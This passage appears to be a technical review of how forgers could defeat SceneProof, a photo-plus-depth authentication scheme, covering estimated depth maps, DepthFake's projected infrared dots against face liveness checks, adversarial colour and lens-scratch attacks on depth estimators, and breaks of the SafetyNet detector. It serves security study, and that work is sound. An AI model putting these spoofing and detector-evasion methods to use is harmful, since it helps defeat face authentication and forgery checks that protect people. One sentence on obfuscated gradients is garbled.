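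Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, tested 11 recent models on 4,406 images from seven datasets, including SceneProof's own source, NYU v2. They divided the error at each pixel by the true distance and averaged the results. On NYU v2, the average error ranged from 6.1% to 10.7%, depending on the model and on whether it received the camera's focal length. The best model, MoGe-3, averaged 6.1% with the focal length and 6.9% without it. MoGe-3's listed training data does not include NYU v2.

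Much of this error comes from scale. When Jiang and colleagues multiplied each of MoGe-3's maps by the single factor that best fitted the true distances, the error fell to 3.3%. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Across the seven datasets, the model with the fewest failures failed on 7.7% of images. In 78.8% of all failures, the shapes were right and only the scale was wrong. Pictures of an empty table were especially difficult, probably because they contain almost nothing of a familiar size.

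A scale error could make a robot crash, but it is a much smaller problem for a forger, because a uniformly enlarged room still fits the photograph. The forger can also correct the scale by measuring or looking up one length in the scene.

Knowing the camera's focal length also reduces the error. *FoundationGeo* (2026) reports that MoGe-2, an earlier version of the best model, had an average error of 18.1% on the KITTI street scenes. Jiang and colleagues got almost the same figure, 17.9%, but it fell to 8.7% when they supplied the focal length. A forger who took the photograph can easily find the focal length.

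The estimated maps are still less accurate than a sensor's. At 2 m, an error of 3.3% is 6.6 cm, or about six depth steps of the first Kinect. At 4 m it is 13 cm, or about three steps. But Bob has no measured map to compare with the forgery, so these errors matter only if they make the map look wrong beside the photograph. We can't tell from the averages how often that happens. A smooth error of 6 cm across a wall would be hard to notice, but the same error along the edge of a wardrobe might blur the outline that the classifier checks.

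### Checks against estimated depth

SceneProof's results cover only the 2014 estimator. If the classifier learned to reject that estimator's maps by some trait, such as soft edges, it may accept fake maps that lack the trait. The published accuracy for fakes therefore gives little idea of how many maps from modern estimators it would accept.

Kawachi and Matsuura tested three recent depth estimators in a related setting. Their system authenticates a place by comparing a new RGBD image with one the user enrolled earlier, and the attacker submits a photograph with depth from one of the estimators. A separate classifier checks for forgeries by testing whether the two views are geometrically consistent. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine image, so guessing would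 give an AUC of 0.5.

When the attacker could only estimate the camera's intrinsics, such as the focal length and the position of the image centre, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.997 to 0.999. When the attacker knew them exactly, the AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.61. The classifier had apparently learned to detect mainly the errors that wrong intrinsics cause.

The focal length setting matters because the calculated distance to an object is proportional to it. Rearranging the formula for the object's width gives d = f · W / w. If the forger assumes a focal length of 550 pixels when the true value is 500, the 0.8 m door that spans 200 pixels appears to be 2.2 m away rather than 2 m. The forged view then shows a larger room than the enrolled one.

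Kawachi and Matsuura report that a retrained classifier can still use one cue, the mismatch that remains after software aligns the two views as well as it can. The original SceneProof could not use this cue because Alice sends only one photograph and one depth map. If she had to send several views of the room, the forger would need maps that agree with each other as well as with their photographs. That would be harder, though the forger could adjust the maps together until they agreed.

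Depth estimators usually return smooth, complete maps, so checking for the sensor's own defects could expose a forged map without a second view. The forger can imitate the sensor's holes and depth levels, but a hole in the middle of a matt wall would look odd, so the holes would have to go on glass, on shiny metal and beside the edges of objects.

An attacker can also estimate a depth map and then apply the small adversarial changes described in earlier sections. An estimated map is probably closer to the decision boundary than a map from a different room, since its shapes already fit the picture. If the classifier rejects the estimated map, a smaller change may be enough to get it accepted. No result for SceneProof covers this combination.

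### False depth through a working camera

In *DepthFake*, Wu and colleagues attacked the liveness checks of face-authentication systems. The attacker estimates a depth map of the victim's face from a single picture, then tricks the camera into measuring that shape on a flat print.

The estimated shapes differed from the true ones by less than 2% on a normalised scale. On their own, they passed the depth checks of three commercial systems almost every time, apparently when supplied directly as data. These checks used only the depth map. Faces are an easy case because they all have much the same shape, so this success rate may not carry over to rooms.

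To get the false shape into the camera, Wu and colleagues used the way a structured-light sensor measures distance. During calibration, the camera stores a picture of its projected dots on a flat surface at a known distance d_ref. Later it finds the same dots in the scene and measures how far each has shifted from its stored position. With Δx for this shift in pixels, and b and f again for the baseline and the focal length, the depth is

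d = d_ref · b · f / (b · f − d_ref · Δx).

This is the usual triangulation formula for structured light, with shifts measured from the stored picture. If Δx is zero, the surface is at the reference distance. For the first Kinect, b · f is about 43.5 when distances are in metres. Shifting a dot on a sheet of paper 1 m away by only about 1.3 pixels therefore makes the camera place it 3 cm nearer, which is roughly how far a nose stands out from a face.

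The camera measures where the dots are but cannot distinguish its own projector's dots from another's. Most such cameras also always project the same pattern. An attacker can therefore record the pattern from another camera of the same model, move the dots by the amounts the formula gives for the desired shape, and project the result onto the print. The camera then computes depth from the false dots as it normally would.

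Against systems that also check the colour image for signs of a print, Wu and colleagues altered the photograph as well, using the confidence scores that the systems returned. They tested 50 people: 20 from each of two face datasets, plus 10 volunteers. The table gives the share of video frames that passed each liveness check at its default threshold.

| System | Depth check, average | Depth and colour checks, dataset faces | Depth and colour checks, volunteers |
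|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | 73.3% | 45.1% to 49.0% | 72.5% |
| Baidu Cloud | 68.8% | 38.0% to 45.0% | 61.1% |
| 3DiVi | 96.0% | 56.2% to 71.2% | 78.1% |

The average success rate was 79.4% against depth checks. Against depth and colour checks together, it was 59.4% according to the paper's summary but 57.4% according to the results section, which is closer to the average of the three systems. Both figures give the ten volunteers as much weight as each group of 20 dataset faces. Counting every person equally lowers the rate to about 55%. Wu and colleagues attribute the better results for volunteers to the poor quality of some dataset photographs.

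These are rates per frame, and each test had 1,000 frames. A system that needs only one frame to pass would be easier to fool than the averages suggest, while one that needs many consecutive frames to pass would be harder. On a commercial access-control device, an average of 61% of frames passed, and the longest run of consecutive passing frames ranged from 6 to 26 across ten people. The face comparison accepted every attack that passed the liveness check, because it uses only the colour picture.

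Stricter thresholds made the attack less successful. With both thresholds at 0.8, Tencent's system accepted 12.3% to 15.5% of frames for the dataset faces and 47.5% for the volunteers. 3DiVi's still accepted 59.5% to 78.9%, depending on the group. Stricter thresholds would also reject more genuine users, which the attack results do not measure.

### Conditions and remedies

DepthFake needs physical access to the target device, a camera of the same model and a suitable photograph of the victim. The attack passed the combined checks less often when the photograph had a low resolution or showed the face from a steep angle. The attacker's projector also had to be within about 5 cm of the camera, and the success rate dropped to 30% when it was more than 6 cm to the side. Room lighting had almost no effect on the false depth because the projected dots are infrared.

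Someone attacking a door lock has to do all this at another person's device, possibly in view of others. A forger who wants to fool Bob can work at home with their own camera and try as many times as necessary, which would remove most of the practical obstacles in *DepthFake*.

A whole scene would be harder to fake than a face. To make a sheet 1 m away look like a wall at 4 m, a Kinect's dots would have to shift by about 33 pixels, compared with 1.3 for the tip of a nose. At the edge of a wardrobe in front of that wall, neighbouring dots would need very different shifts, so the projected pattern would have gaps or overlaps there. The false pattern would also have to cover the whole picture, but Wu and colleagues point out that an ordinary infrared projector covers only a limited area. They suggest checking how much of the image has depth values. Their experiments do not include rooms, so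 the success rate for a bedroom is unknown.

The first of their two main remedies is to randomize the dot pattern. An attacker could then no longer use a pattern recorded earlier, and would have to capture the current one, compute the shifts and project the result before the pattern changed again. This seems sound, since it removes the weakness that makes the attack practical. The protection would depend on how quickly the pattern changes, because anyone with an infrared camera can still record the dots. The depth camera would also need a reference picture for every pattern it might use, which could complicate calibration.

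The second remedy is a better liveness model that can recognise forged depth or adversarial changes in the print. Manufacturers could add it to existing devices through software. It is less convincing as a lasting solution because a more accurate projection leaves fewer errors for the model to detect. Wu and colleagues propose both remedies without testing them.

The experiments used only structured-light cameras. Moving dots would not by itself produce the desired depth in a time-of-flight camera, where an attacker would have to imitate the timing of the light.

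Stereo cameras have their own weakness because they depend on finding the same point in two pictures. DoubleStar, an earlier attack cited by Wu and colleagues, used light to create false depths and manipulate a drone, but it could produce only coarse shapes. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* describes a simpler way to interfere with a commercial stereo camera. A scratch on the cover of one lens spread bright light into a streak, and in the affected region the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 m away when the real surface was at 21 m, even though the other lens was clean. This method would be of little use for forging a bedroom because the attacker controls only the position and direction of the streak.

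### Depth computed from colour

On a device that computes depth from its own colour picture, a change to the colours reaches the classifier twice, once directly and once through the estimated depth. If E(c) is the depth map that the estimator computes from the colour image c, a small change δ gives

s(c + δ, E(c + δ)) ≈ s(c, E(c)) + (g_c + Jᵀg_d) · δ.

Here s is the classifier's score, and g_c and g_d are its gradients with respect to colour and depth. The matrix J describes how each estimated distance changes with each colour value, and Jᵀ is its transpose. With a depth sensor, J would be zero, because editing the colour file does not change the measured distances. If depth is instead estimated from colour, the attacker can search over colour alone and still change both inputs. A colour change's direct effect on the score and its effect through depth may reinforce or oppose each other, and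 a search that follows the combined gradient accounts for both.

Depth computed from an attacked image can't protect a fusion model the way an independent second channel can, because all its information comes from that image.

*Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2020) searched for small colour changes that would make an estimator return a chosen depth map. When each colour value could change by up to 2% of its range, the attack made whole street scenes appear 10% nearer or farther, and the predicted distances were within about 0.5% of the chosen ones. With a limit one-tenth that size, they were still within about 3%. The attack could also remove a car from the depth map or replace one street's layout with another's.

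The chosen map had to be reasonably plausible for the estimator. Turning street scenes upside down left an error of about 15% even with the largest changes allowed, apparently because the training pictures nearly always had the road at the bottom. An estimator trained on indoor scenes did not have this bias, and turning its scenes upside down was easier than mirroring them from left to right. Changes made for one network did not work on another, but changes optimised for several networks at once fooled all of them equally well. An attacker without access to the estimator would therefore need a good guess about which models it might be.

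Two other papers from 2020 reached similar conclusions with different methods. In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues made estimators place selected cars and people at three to four times their true distance, for example at 80 m instead of 20 m. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues designed patterns that caused false distance estimates in the parts of the picture where they appeared.

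For a classifier that checks whether colour and depth match, this kind of attack is mainly useful for sabotage. A forger usually has no mismatch to hide, because the device computes the depth map from the forged picture itself. But someone could alter Alice's genuine photograph so that the computed map showed a different room. The photograph would look the same to Bob, but its colour and depth would no longer match, so the classifier should reject the pair.

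### Light and scratches

Later attacks on estimators changed the light that enters the camera, so the attacker did not need access to the colour file. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues projected coloured patterns onto objects in a one-twelfth-scale model room. In this black-box attack, they photographed each pattern in place, ran the estimator on the picture, and used the resulting depth map to choose the next patterns.

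The attack aimed to make an object disappear into the background. Its score is the fraction of the object's original depth difference from the background that remains, averaged over the object's pixels. The score is 1 if the object is fully present in the depth map and 0 if it has vanished. For a locker in front of a wall, the attack reduced the score to 0.312 with the small version of Depth Anything v2, a modern depth estimator. Most of the locker took on the wall's distance, but its edges remained.

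The search ran for up to 1,700 rounds of 32 patterns each, or about 54,000 photographs. *DepthFake* needed no such search for the depth part of its attack because the sensor's formula gives the right shift for every dot. An estimator has no equally simple formula that connects a patch of light with a distance. Patterns optimised in simulation worked much less well in the real scene, so Kusakabe and colleagues ran the search with the real camera and projector. The projected patterns were plainly visible, so a person looking at the photograph would probably notice them.

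*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* describes an attack that looks less suspicious. The attacker makes one or two small scratches on a camera's lens or protective cover. The picture looks normal until a bright, compact light such as a headlight shines through the scratches and produces a streak near the target. The estimator then treats the streak as part of the scene.

In tests on images from a driving dataset, the best scratches made vehicles appear up to 32% nearer with one depth estimator and up to 36% farther away with another, both at night. Random scratches changed the average distance by only 3.3% and 6.2% with the same two estimators, so most of the effect came from the choice of position and angle. Scratches designed for one set of scenes kept 24% to 92% of their effect on vehicles and scenes the attacker had not used, provided the viewing geometry was similar.

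The effect also appeared with real cameras. A car that appeared 20 m away with a clean camera appeared about 26 m away through a scratched cover. When the researchers switched off the car's lights in the night-time tests, the average change was close to zero. Three defences did not solve the problem. Removing flare reduced the error but could also remove real parts of the scene, general image enhancement sometimes made the error worse, and a model trained on attacked images failed against new scratches designed for it.

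These experiments concern vehicles at driving distances, mostly with bright lights in view. A bedroom lamp might have a similar effect on an indoor camera, but that needs a separate test. The attack makes a region appear nearer or farther, but the attacker can't control its detailed shape, so the attack is better suited to spoiling Alice's genuine pictures than to forging a new scene.

### Access and knowledge

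The table compares these routes with a small edit to a stored depth map.

| Route | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Control over depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit to a stored map | Depth file or data stream | Classifier's gradient, or a similar network | Every pixel, within the budget |
| Estimated map | Depth file or data stream | A public estimator; the focal length helps | Whole map, following the picture |
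| False infrared dots (Wu and colleagues) | Space in front of the camera | Camera model and dot pattern; colour-check scores if there is a colour check | Detailed shape of a face |
| Colour change before depth estimation | Colour file or data stream | Estimator's gradient, or several likely estimators | Whole scene or one object, within limits |
| Projected coloured light (Kusakabe and colleagues) | The object, for thousands of attempts | Estimator's depth maps | Parts of one object |
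| Scratched lens or cover | The camera, once | Approximate camera settings and outputs of a similar model | One region, in bright light |

The small edit gives the most precise control but requires some knowledge of the classifier. An estimated map doesn't, because it imitates a correct depth map instead of exploiting a weakness in the network. It is probably the easiest way to attack SceneProof as Lu and colleagues designed it, since the forger already has the photograph, controls the files and can download an estimator. Results from face and place authentication strongly suggest that a convincing map is not difficult to produce, but no one has measured the success rate against SceneProof's own classifier.

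Both routes require replacing the depth data after capture. If the camera prevents that, the forger has to make the sensor record false depths.

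## Detecting and rejecting altered inputs

SceneProof uses SafetyNet to stop a forger who edits the depth file. SafetyNet is Lu and colleagues' architecture, which adds a detector to an ordinary image classifier. The classifier labels each pair of image and depth map real or fake. The detector examines the classifier's internal values, and if they resemble those of an altered input, the system rejects the pair whatever its label.

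Zheng and colleagues' detector for household objects measures how far the classifier's internal values are from a class average. SafetyNet compares these values with many stored examples, using a method designed to leave an attacker without a usable gradient.

### From activations to a code

The units in VGG19, SceneProof's classifier, are mostly ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). An input crosses many boundaries at which some unit switches on or off as it moves into one of the sparsely trained pockets that Lu and colleagues blame for adversarial examples. The detector is therefore based on the hypothesis that the combination of active units in the last layers will differ from that of any ordinary input.

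The detector first reduces each activation to a whole number by comparing it with one or more thresholds. *Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods* (Joosse, 2021) gives an example with five activations, 0.2, 0, 0.6, 3.21 and 0.3, and a threshold of 0.43. Only the third and fourth activations exceed the threshold, so the five are coded as (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). With three thresholds, each activation would fall into one of four levels.

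A support vector machine then compares the code with codes from its training examples, some natural and some adversarial. Its score for a code c is

f(c) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b.

Here cᵢ is a stored code, αᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. The label yᵢ is +1 for a natural example and −1 for an adversarial one, so a positive score means "accept". The exponential is the radial basis kernel, which equals 1 if the two codes are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ.

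Suppose the machine has stored just two codes, each with weight 1, and b is 0. The natural one is (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) and the adversarial one is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). For binary codes, the squared distance is the number of places in which they differ. The new code differs from the natural one in one place and from the adversarial one in three. With σ = 1, its score is

exp(−1/2) − exp(−3/2) = 0.607 − 0.223 = 0.384,

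and the detector accepts the input.

### Why a narrow kernel gives almost no gradient

An attacker who wants to raise this score needs to know how it responds to small changes. For one stored code at distance r, the size of the kernel's gradient is

(r / σ²) · exp(−r² / 2σ²).

In the example, the gradient from the natural code is 0.607. If σ shrinks to 0.2, the gradient falls to about 0.00009 and the score to about 0.000004, so the kernel gives almost no guidance unless the code already matches a stored one. Distances are much greater in practice because SceneProof's main detector reads a layer with 4,096 activations. If two codes differ in 400 places and σ is 2, the gradient is about 10⁻²¹.

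The thresholds block the gradient even more completely. In the example, the third activation can fall from 0.6 to 0.44 without changing the code, so the slope of the code is zero. The gradient of the detector's score with respect to the depth map is therefore also zero, however wide the kernel is.

Neither obstacle removes the solutions that the attacker is looking for. The logarithm of a single kernel term is −‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ², whose gradient points straight at the stored code and grows with distance. An attacker who knows the stored codes can thus ignore the exponential and try to reduce the distance to a natural one. The attacker can also replace the thresholds during the search with a smooth curve, as Zheng and colleagues did with theirs:

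1 / (1 + exp(−λ(a − 0.43))),

where a is the activation. With λ = 10, the example's code becomes roughly (0.09, 0.01, 0.85, 1.00, 0.21). This is only an approximation of the true code, but it changes when the activations change. A larger λ approximates the code better and flattens the curve. At λ = 100, the slope at the third activation drops from 1.3 to about 0.000004.

Lu and colleagues also argue that the attacker's problem is hard in principle. They describe a unit that responds only when some input value is close to 0 or 1. The inputs that switch this unit on form two separate regions, and an attacker moving in small steps from one to the other has to pass through inputs that switch it off. They conclude that finding an adversarial example with a prescribed code is intractable.

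That conclusion is too strong. Ordinary attacks on neural networks also search spaces with many separate solutions, and they usually succeed because they need to find only one. Similarly, a forger can use any code that the detector accepts.

### Type I and type II attacks

In a type I attack, the attacker ignores the detector and tries only to make an altered input that looks natural and that the classifier mislabels. A type II attack must also get past the detector. Only the final decision matters to the attacker, so a type I attack is useful only if the detector happens to miss it.

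Lu and colleagues designed an adaptive type II gradient attack against their own defence on SceneProof. They replaced the thresholds with a smooth curve, widened the kernel, and searched for a change that would defeat both parts of the system. They also counted transfer attacks from retrained substitutes, and from substitutes with detectors, as type II.

They compared SafetyNet with a detector by Metzen and colleagues, a small neural network that uses the original activations without converting them into codes. The single-layer version of SafetyNet has one detector, on the last hidden layer of VGG19. The three-layer version adds detectors on two earlier layers and rejects a pair if any of the three flags it. The table shows the share of fakes that the complete system accepted in the subset of 3,200 test pairs.

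| Attack | Type | Metzen and colleagues' detector | SafetyNet, one layer | SafetyNet, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.4% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Gradient attack on the classifier | I | 13.4% | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Transfer from VGG19, one-step sign method | I | 14.9% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| Transfer from ResNet, gradient descent | I | 15.3% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Transfer from ResNet, one-step sign method | I | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
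| Gradient attack on classifier and detector | II | 26.3% | 16.3% | 13.2% |
| Transfer from VGG19 retrained on adversarial examples | II | 17.1% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Transfer from VGG19 with a detector | II | 13.7% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Transfer from ResNet retrained on adversarial examples | II | 8.5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Transfer from ResNet with a detector | II | 17.6% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Without an attack, the single detector rejected 9.4% of the real pairs that the classifier had accepted. Including the few that the classifier got wrong, one in ten of Alice's real pairs would fail.

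### Do the attacks fail?

Lu and colleagues write that type I and type II attacks on SceneProof fail. This fairly describes their results for type I attacks. The gradient attack on the classifier raised false-to-true errors only from 9.7% to 9.9%, although it doubled them without a detector. The increase was also small across the whole test split, where the system with detectors on two layers accepted about 6.6% of the fakes before the attack and 7.4% after it. However, the detectors were trained on the same kind of attack.

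The type II gradient attack raised the error rate from 9.7% to 16.3%, the same rate at which the classifier without a detector accepted unaltered fakes. An attacker with full access therefore cancelled the detector's improvement on unaltered data. The detector was still useful, because a gradient attack on the classifier alone had raised the error rate to 32.8%. If half of the pairs Bob receives are fake and forgers attack all of them, about one in seven accepted pairs is fake with the detector, compared with one in four without it.

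The averages in the paper make the attacks look weaker than they are. Across the five type II attacks, the single detector's average error rate is 9.6%, slightly less than with no attack. The two attacks transferred from ResNet got fewer fakes accepted than submitting the pairs unaltered. A forger who noticed this would switch to another attack or submit the original pair, so the relevant error rate is the 17.2% reached by the best attack.

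That best attack was a transfer from another network. Against the single detector, it did slightly better than the white-box attack, but the difference could be chance. Against the three-layer version, it did better by four percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance if half of the subset was fake. An attacker with full access can also run the transfer attack, so the white-box attack should do at least as well. The white-box search must have missed many changes that would have worked.

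The detector also does little to protect Alice from sabotage. Under the type I gradient attack, the classifier labelled 55.3% of the genuine pairs fake. The detector flagged most of these as altered, so only 5.0% count as errors of the complete system, but the system still refuses flagged pairs. The detector rejected another 6.1% that the classifier accepted, so about 61% of the genuine pairs failed.

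Results on ordinary colour images show a similar spread between attacks. On ImageNet, 45.3% of the inputs from a type II attack based on DeepFool were both mislabelled and undetected. Lu and colleagues then added a rule that rejects an image if the second-highest class probability is more than half of the highest. This cut the rate to 2.3%, because DeepFool barely crosses the decision boundary and so leaves the top two probabilities close together. The rate for an attack that changes as few values as possible fell only from 25.2% to 23.2%. The rule also rejected 11% of unaltered images. Lu and colleagues do not mention such a rule in their SceneProof results.

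### Unfamiliar fakes

Lu and colleagues also wanted the detector to reject kinds of data that the classifier had never seen, because the classifier's label is unreliable there. To be accepted, such a pair has to pass both parts of the system. The classifier accepted 23.5% of the pairs with blank depth maps, and the detectors let through 18.0% of those, so the system accepted

0.235 × 0.180 = 4.2%.

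The same calculation gives the other rates.

| Unfamiliar data | Share of classifier's acceptances that the detectors rejected | Accepted by the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Blank depth map | 82.0% | 4.2% |
| Shrunk and re-enlarged | 87.6% | 3.1% |
| Heavily compressed | 81.8% | 11.6% |
| Sintel film | 61.4% | 27.9% |
| Middlebury stereo | 47.8% | 39.7% |

The reported average of 17.3% falls to about 6.8% if every pair counts equally, because Sintel and Middlebury supply only 84 of the 4,431 pairs. Neither average predicts the rate Bob would see, which depends on the kinds of fake people send him. Lu and colleagues attribute the 17.3% to the single detector, but the underlying figures come from a version with two detectors. The single detector would let through at least as many fakes.

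The detectors performed well on blank and reprocessed files but poorly on the rendered Sintel data, so a forger who renders a whole room would still have a fair chance of evading them.

The paper treats the Middlebury images as renderings, but they are photographs, so the 39.7% acceptance rate means the system rejected about 60% of these genuine scenes. The detectors flagged 46.6% of the Middlebury data as altered, compared with 12.7% of the real Kinect pairs. They seem to respond to unfamiliar inputs in general, which is partly what Lu and colleagues intended, but that includes images from unfamiliar cameras.

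### Obfuscated gradients

The year after SafetyNet appeared, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all described as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they deprived an attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

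"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examthe nine defenses, and SafetyNet was not one of them. However, SafetyNet uses thresholds to turn network activations into a discrete code, and these fit the paper's description of "shattered gradients", which are missing or wrong because some step of the calculation has no usable slope. The paper's attack runs the real calculation forwards and substitutes a smooth approximation only when working backwards to find the gradient. Against SafetyNet, the attacker would compute the true code and detector score at every step, and use the slope of a smooth curve to decide how to change the input.

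Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, turns continuous values into discrete codes as SafetyNet does, but it encodes pixels rather than activations. When each colour value could change by up to 0.031 of its range, the defence kept 50% accuracy under the attack its designers used. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0% at the same limit and to 1% at half that limit.

Athalye and colleagues tried using the smooth approximation on both the forward and backward passes against some of these defences, and found that it either failed or was many times less effective than using it only on the backward pass. Lu and colleagues appear to have attacked SceneProof in this weaker way, because they describe smoothing the objective and attribute their attack's failures to the poor approximation that resulted. Their 16.3% is therefore better read as a lower limit on what a white-box attacker could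 achieve.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that a defence is only hiding its gradients. One is that black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, as happened with SceneProof's three-layer detector. Another is that an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails. Readers can't check SceneProof for this second sign because the published results don't include attack budgets.

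### A substitute for SafetyNet

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller tested SafetyNet in *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018). Carlini and Wagner had evaded ten other detectors in 2017 by adding the detector to the attack's objective, a method that SafetyNet's thresholds and kernel should have blocked. Hashemi and colleagues got around these defenses by training ordinary networks to imitate the system and taking gradients from the imitations.

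No code for SafetyNet was available, so the detector was reimplemented for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The classifier was 99.15% accurate. The outputs of a hidden layer were sorted into four levels, using the quartiles of the positive values as thresholds. A support vector machine with a radial basis kernel, trained on these levels, was 95.15% accurate as a detector. The reimplementation also included the rule about uncertain labels, with a limit of one quarter.

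Their attacker can submit images and see the classifier's raw class scores and the detector's output, but knows neither the parameters nor which layer the detector reads. The attack has three steps:

1. Add random noise of several strengths to the test images, submit them, and record the scores.
2. Train two substitute classifiers to reproduce the class scores, and a substitute detector to reproduce the detector's scores directly from the pixels.
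3. Search for an adversarial example using the substitutes' gradients, and check each candidate against the real system.

The noise lets the substitutes learn how the real system's scores change near each image under attack, which is the only region where they need to imitate it. A candidate counted as a success if it changed the label, passed the confidence rule and got past the detector.

The attack succeeded on 98 of the first 100 digits that SafetyNet had classified correctly and accepted as unaltered. Two older black-box attacks had succeeded at most 17% of the time against SafetyNet, and one of them never succeeded. Someone who had tried only those two attacks could easily have concluded that SafetyNet was robust.

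This result shows that thresholds and a narrow kernel do not stop an attacker who can see the system's scores. SceneProof has the same two features, and a forger with a copy of it would see much more than its scores. The method also doesn't depend on the type of image, so someone could train substitutes for SceneProof on noisy depth maps while leaving the photographs unchanged.

The 98% success rate does not apply to forged pairs. The attacker could choose whichever of the nine wrong digits was easiest to reach, whereas a forger has to get a fake pair classified as real, which was the harder direction under the direct gradient attack. The reimplementation also used a much smaller network and its own thresholds, and Hashemi and colleagues trained its detector on only one kind of adversarial example.

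The size of the changes doesn't transfer to depth maps either. Their average L2 norm was 3.37, which over the 784 pixels of a digit is a typical change of 12% of the range. On a depth map covering 10 m, that would be 1.2 m. But many small changes can add up in a larger image, so an attack on SceneProof might need a far smaller change per pixel. Only an experiment with depth data could show how large the changes would have to be.

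*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) still describes SafetyNet as resilient to both type I and type II attacks and repeats the claim that SceneProof remains robust to known attacks. Its passage on SafetyNet does not mention the result of Hashemi and colleagues, so anyone using it to choose a defence would get the 2017 view of SafetyNet.

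### Proving that undetected attacks exist

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Joosse tried to avoid this uncertainty with a solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying a set of mathematical conditions or proves that none exists. The solver searched for an image that differed from a given MNIST digit by at most 0.002 at each pixel, was misclassified and passed the detector.

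Another detector, separate from SafetyNet, is a neural network that reads the raw pixels. It was 99.99% accurate on a test set of normal images and images altered by the one-step sign method, but the solver found an undetected adversarial example near every one of the 200 digits tested.

The thesis's stand-in for SafetyNet is a linear support vector machine that takes the activations directly as input. It omits the codes and the radial basis kernel, which were supposed to make SafetyNet hard to attack. On the classifier's hidden layer, the stand-in was 69.9% accurate, and 116 of the 200 digits had an undetected adversarial example nearby. Because of the omissions, these figures are weak evidence about SafetyNet itself.

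Across all nine detectors, those that missed fewer of the altered test images tended to have undetected examples near more of the digits, with a correlation of −0.80. Joosse suggests that the detectors had specialised in the one attack they trained on. The classifier was also very fragile, which matters because an undetected example has to fool the classifier as well as the detector. The correlation may not hold elsewhere, since it comes from nine detectors and one small classifier, but it is a good reason not to judge a detector by its accuracy on a familiar attack. SceneProof's type I results on the whole test split measure that kind of accuracy.

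### Attacking the label and the detector together

A type II attacker must both change the classifier's label and evade the detector, and these goals can conflict. The usual method combines them in one weighted sum, but the search may then keep lowering the detector's score long after it is low enough to evade detection, while the label stays unchanged. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) calls this "perturbation waste". Its attack works on one goal at a time, altering the input until the classifier gives a label the attacker wants and then working on the detector.

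The attacker also chooses each step so that it doesn't undo progress on the other goal. For example, suppose an attacker can change two depth values. The direction (1, 0) raises the "real" score fastest, and (−0.6, 0.8) lowers the detector's suspicion fastest. Moving one unit along the first direction would raise suspicion by 0.6. Removing the part of the step that raises suspicion leaves (0.64, 0.48), which raises the "real" score by 0.64 and, for small steps, leaves suspicion unchanged.

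Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four published, previously unbroken detectors with this method and a simpler variant. They set each detector to flag 5% of unaltered images. They also chose in advance the wrong label the classifier had to assign, which makes an attack harder.

| Detector | Attack success in the original evaluation | Success at a budget of 0.01 | Success at a budget of 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
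| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | At most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 100% |

Two of these resemble SafetyNet. Dense Layer Analysis also uses a classifier's hidden activations, but it feeds them to a neural network without reducing them to codes. The steganalysis detector is similar because it rounds its data, converting the differences between neighbouring pixels to whole numbers before counting how often each value follows another. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the counting with a differentiable version, trained a small network on it, and used that network in their attack. They had to rebuild the detector with a simpler final stage, so their result applies most directly to their version.

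None of this proves that the same attack would reach 100% against SceneProof. But a forger could combine it with Athalye and colleagues' forward-and-backward method. Neither technique existed when Lu and colleagues ran their type II attack.

### A detector from 2025

Newer detectors catch standard attacks better, and their designers test them more severely. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) starts from an idea close to SafetyNet's. It reports that an adversarial change often grows abruptly at one or a few of a network's layers, while harmless changes, such as cropping or random noise, rarely do.

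Their detector has two parts, both trained only on unaltered images. One reconstructs the values of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer; a large error concentrated in a few layers suggests that the input was altered. The other transforms the image slightly and measures how much the predicted label changes relative to the internal values. The combined detector reached an AUC of up to 0.9999 against standard attacks on small colour images.

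Yun and colleagues then attacked the classifier and detector together, using the method of Athalye and colleagues for the steps without a usable gradient. Each colour value could change by up to 8/255. When the detector was set to reject 5% of unaltered images, the system withstood only 20.7% to 23.4% of these attacks, depending on how much weight the attacker gave to evading the detector. Rejecting 25% of unaltered images raised this to between 44.5% and 54.3%.

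The attacker's two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, conflicted. For 99.8% of the examples that Yun and colleagues checked, the direction that pushed towards a wrong label also made the detector's first part more likely to flag the input. This conflict made the attack harder but did not prevent it. The system was 97.6% robust against a weaker attack that used no gradients and ignored the detector. That test made the system look far more robust, as the older black-box attacks had done for SafetyNet.

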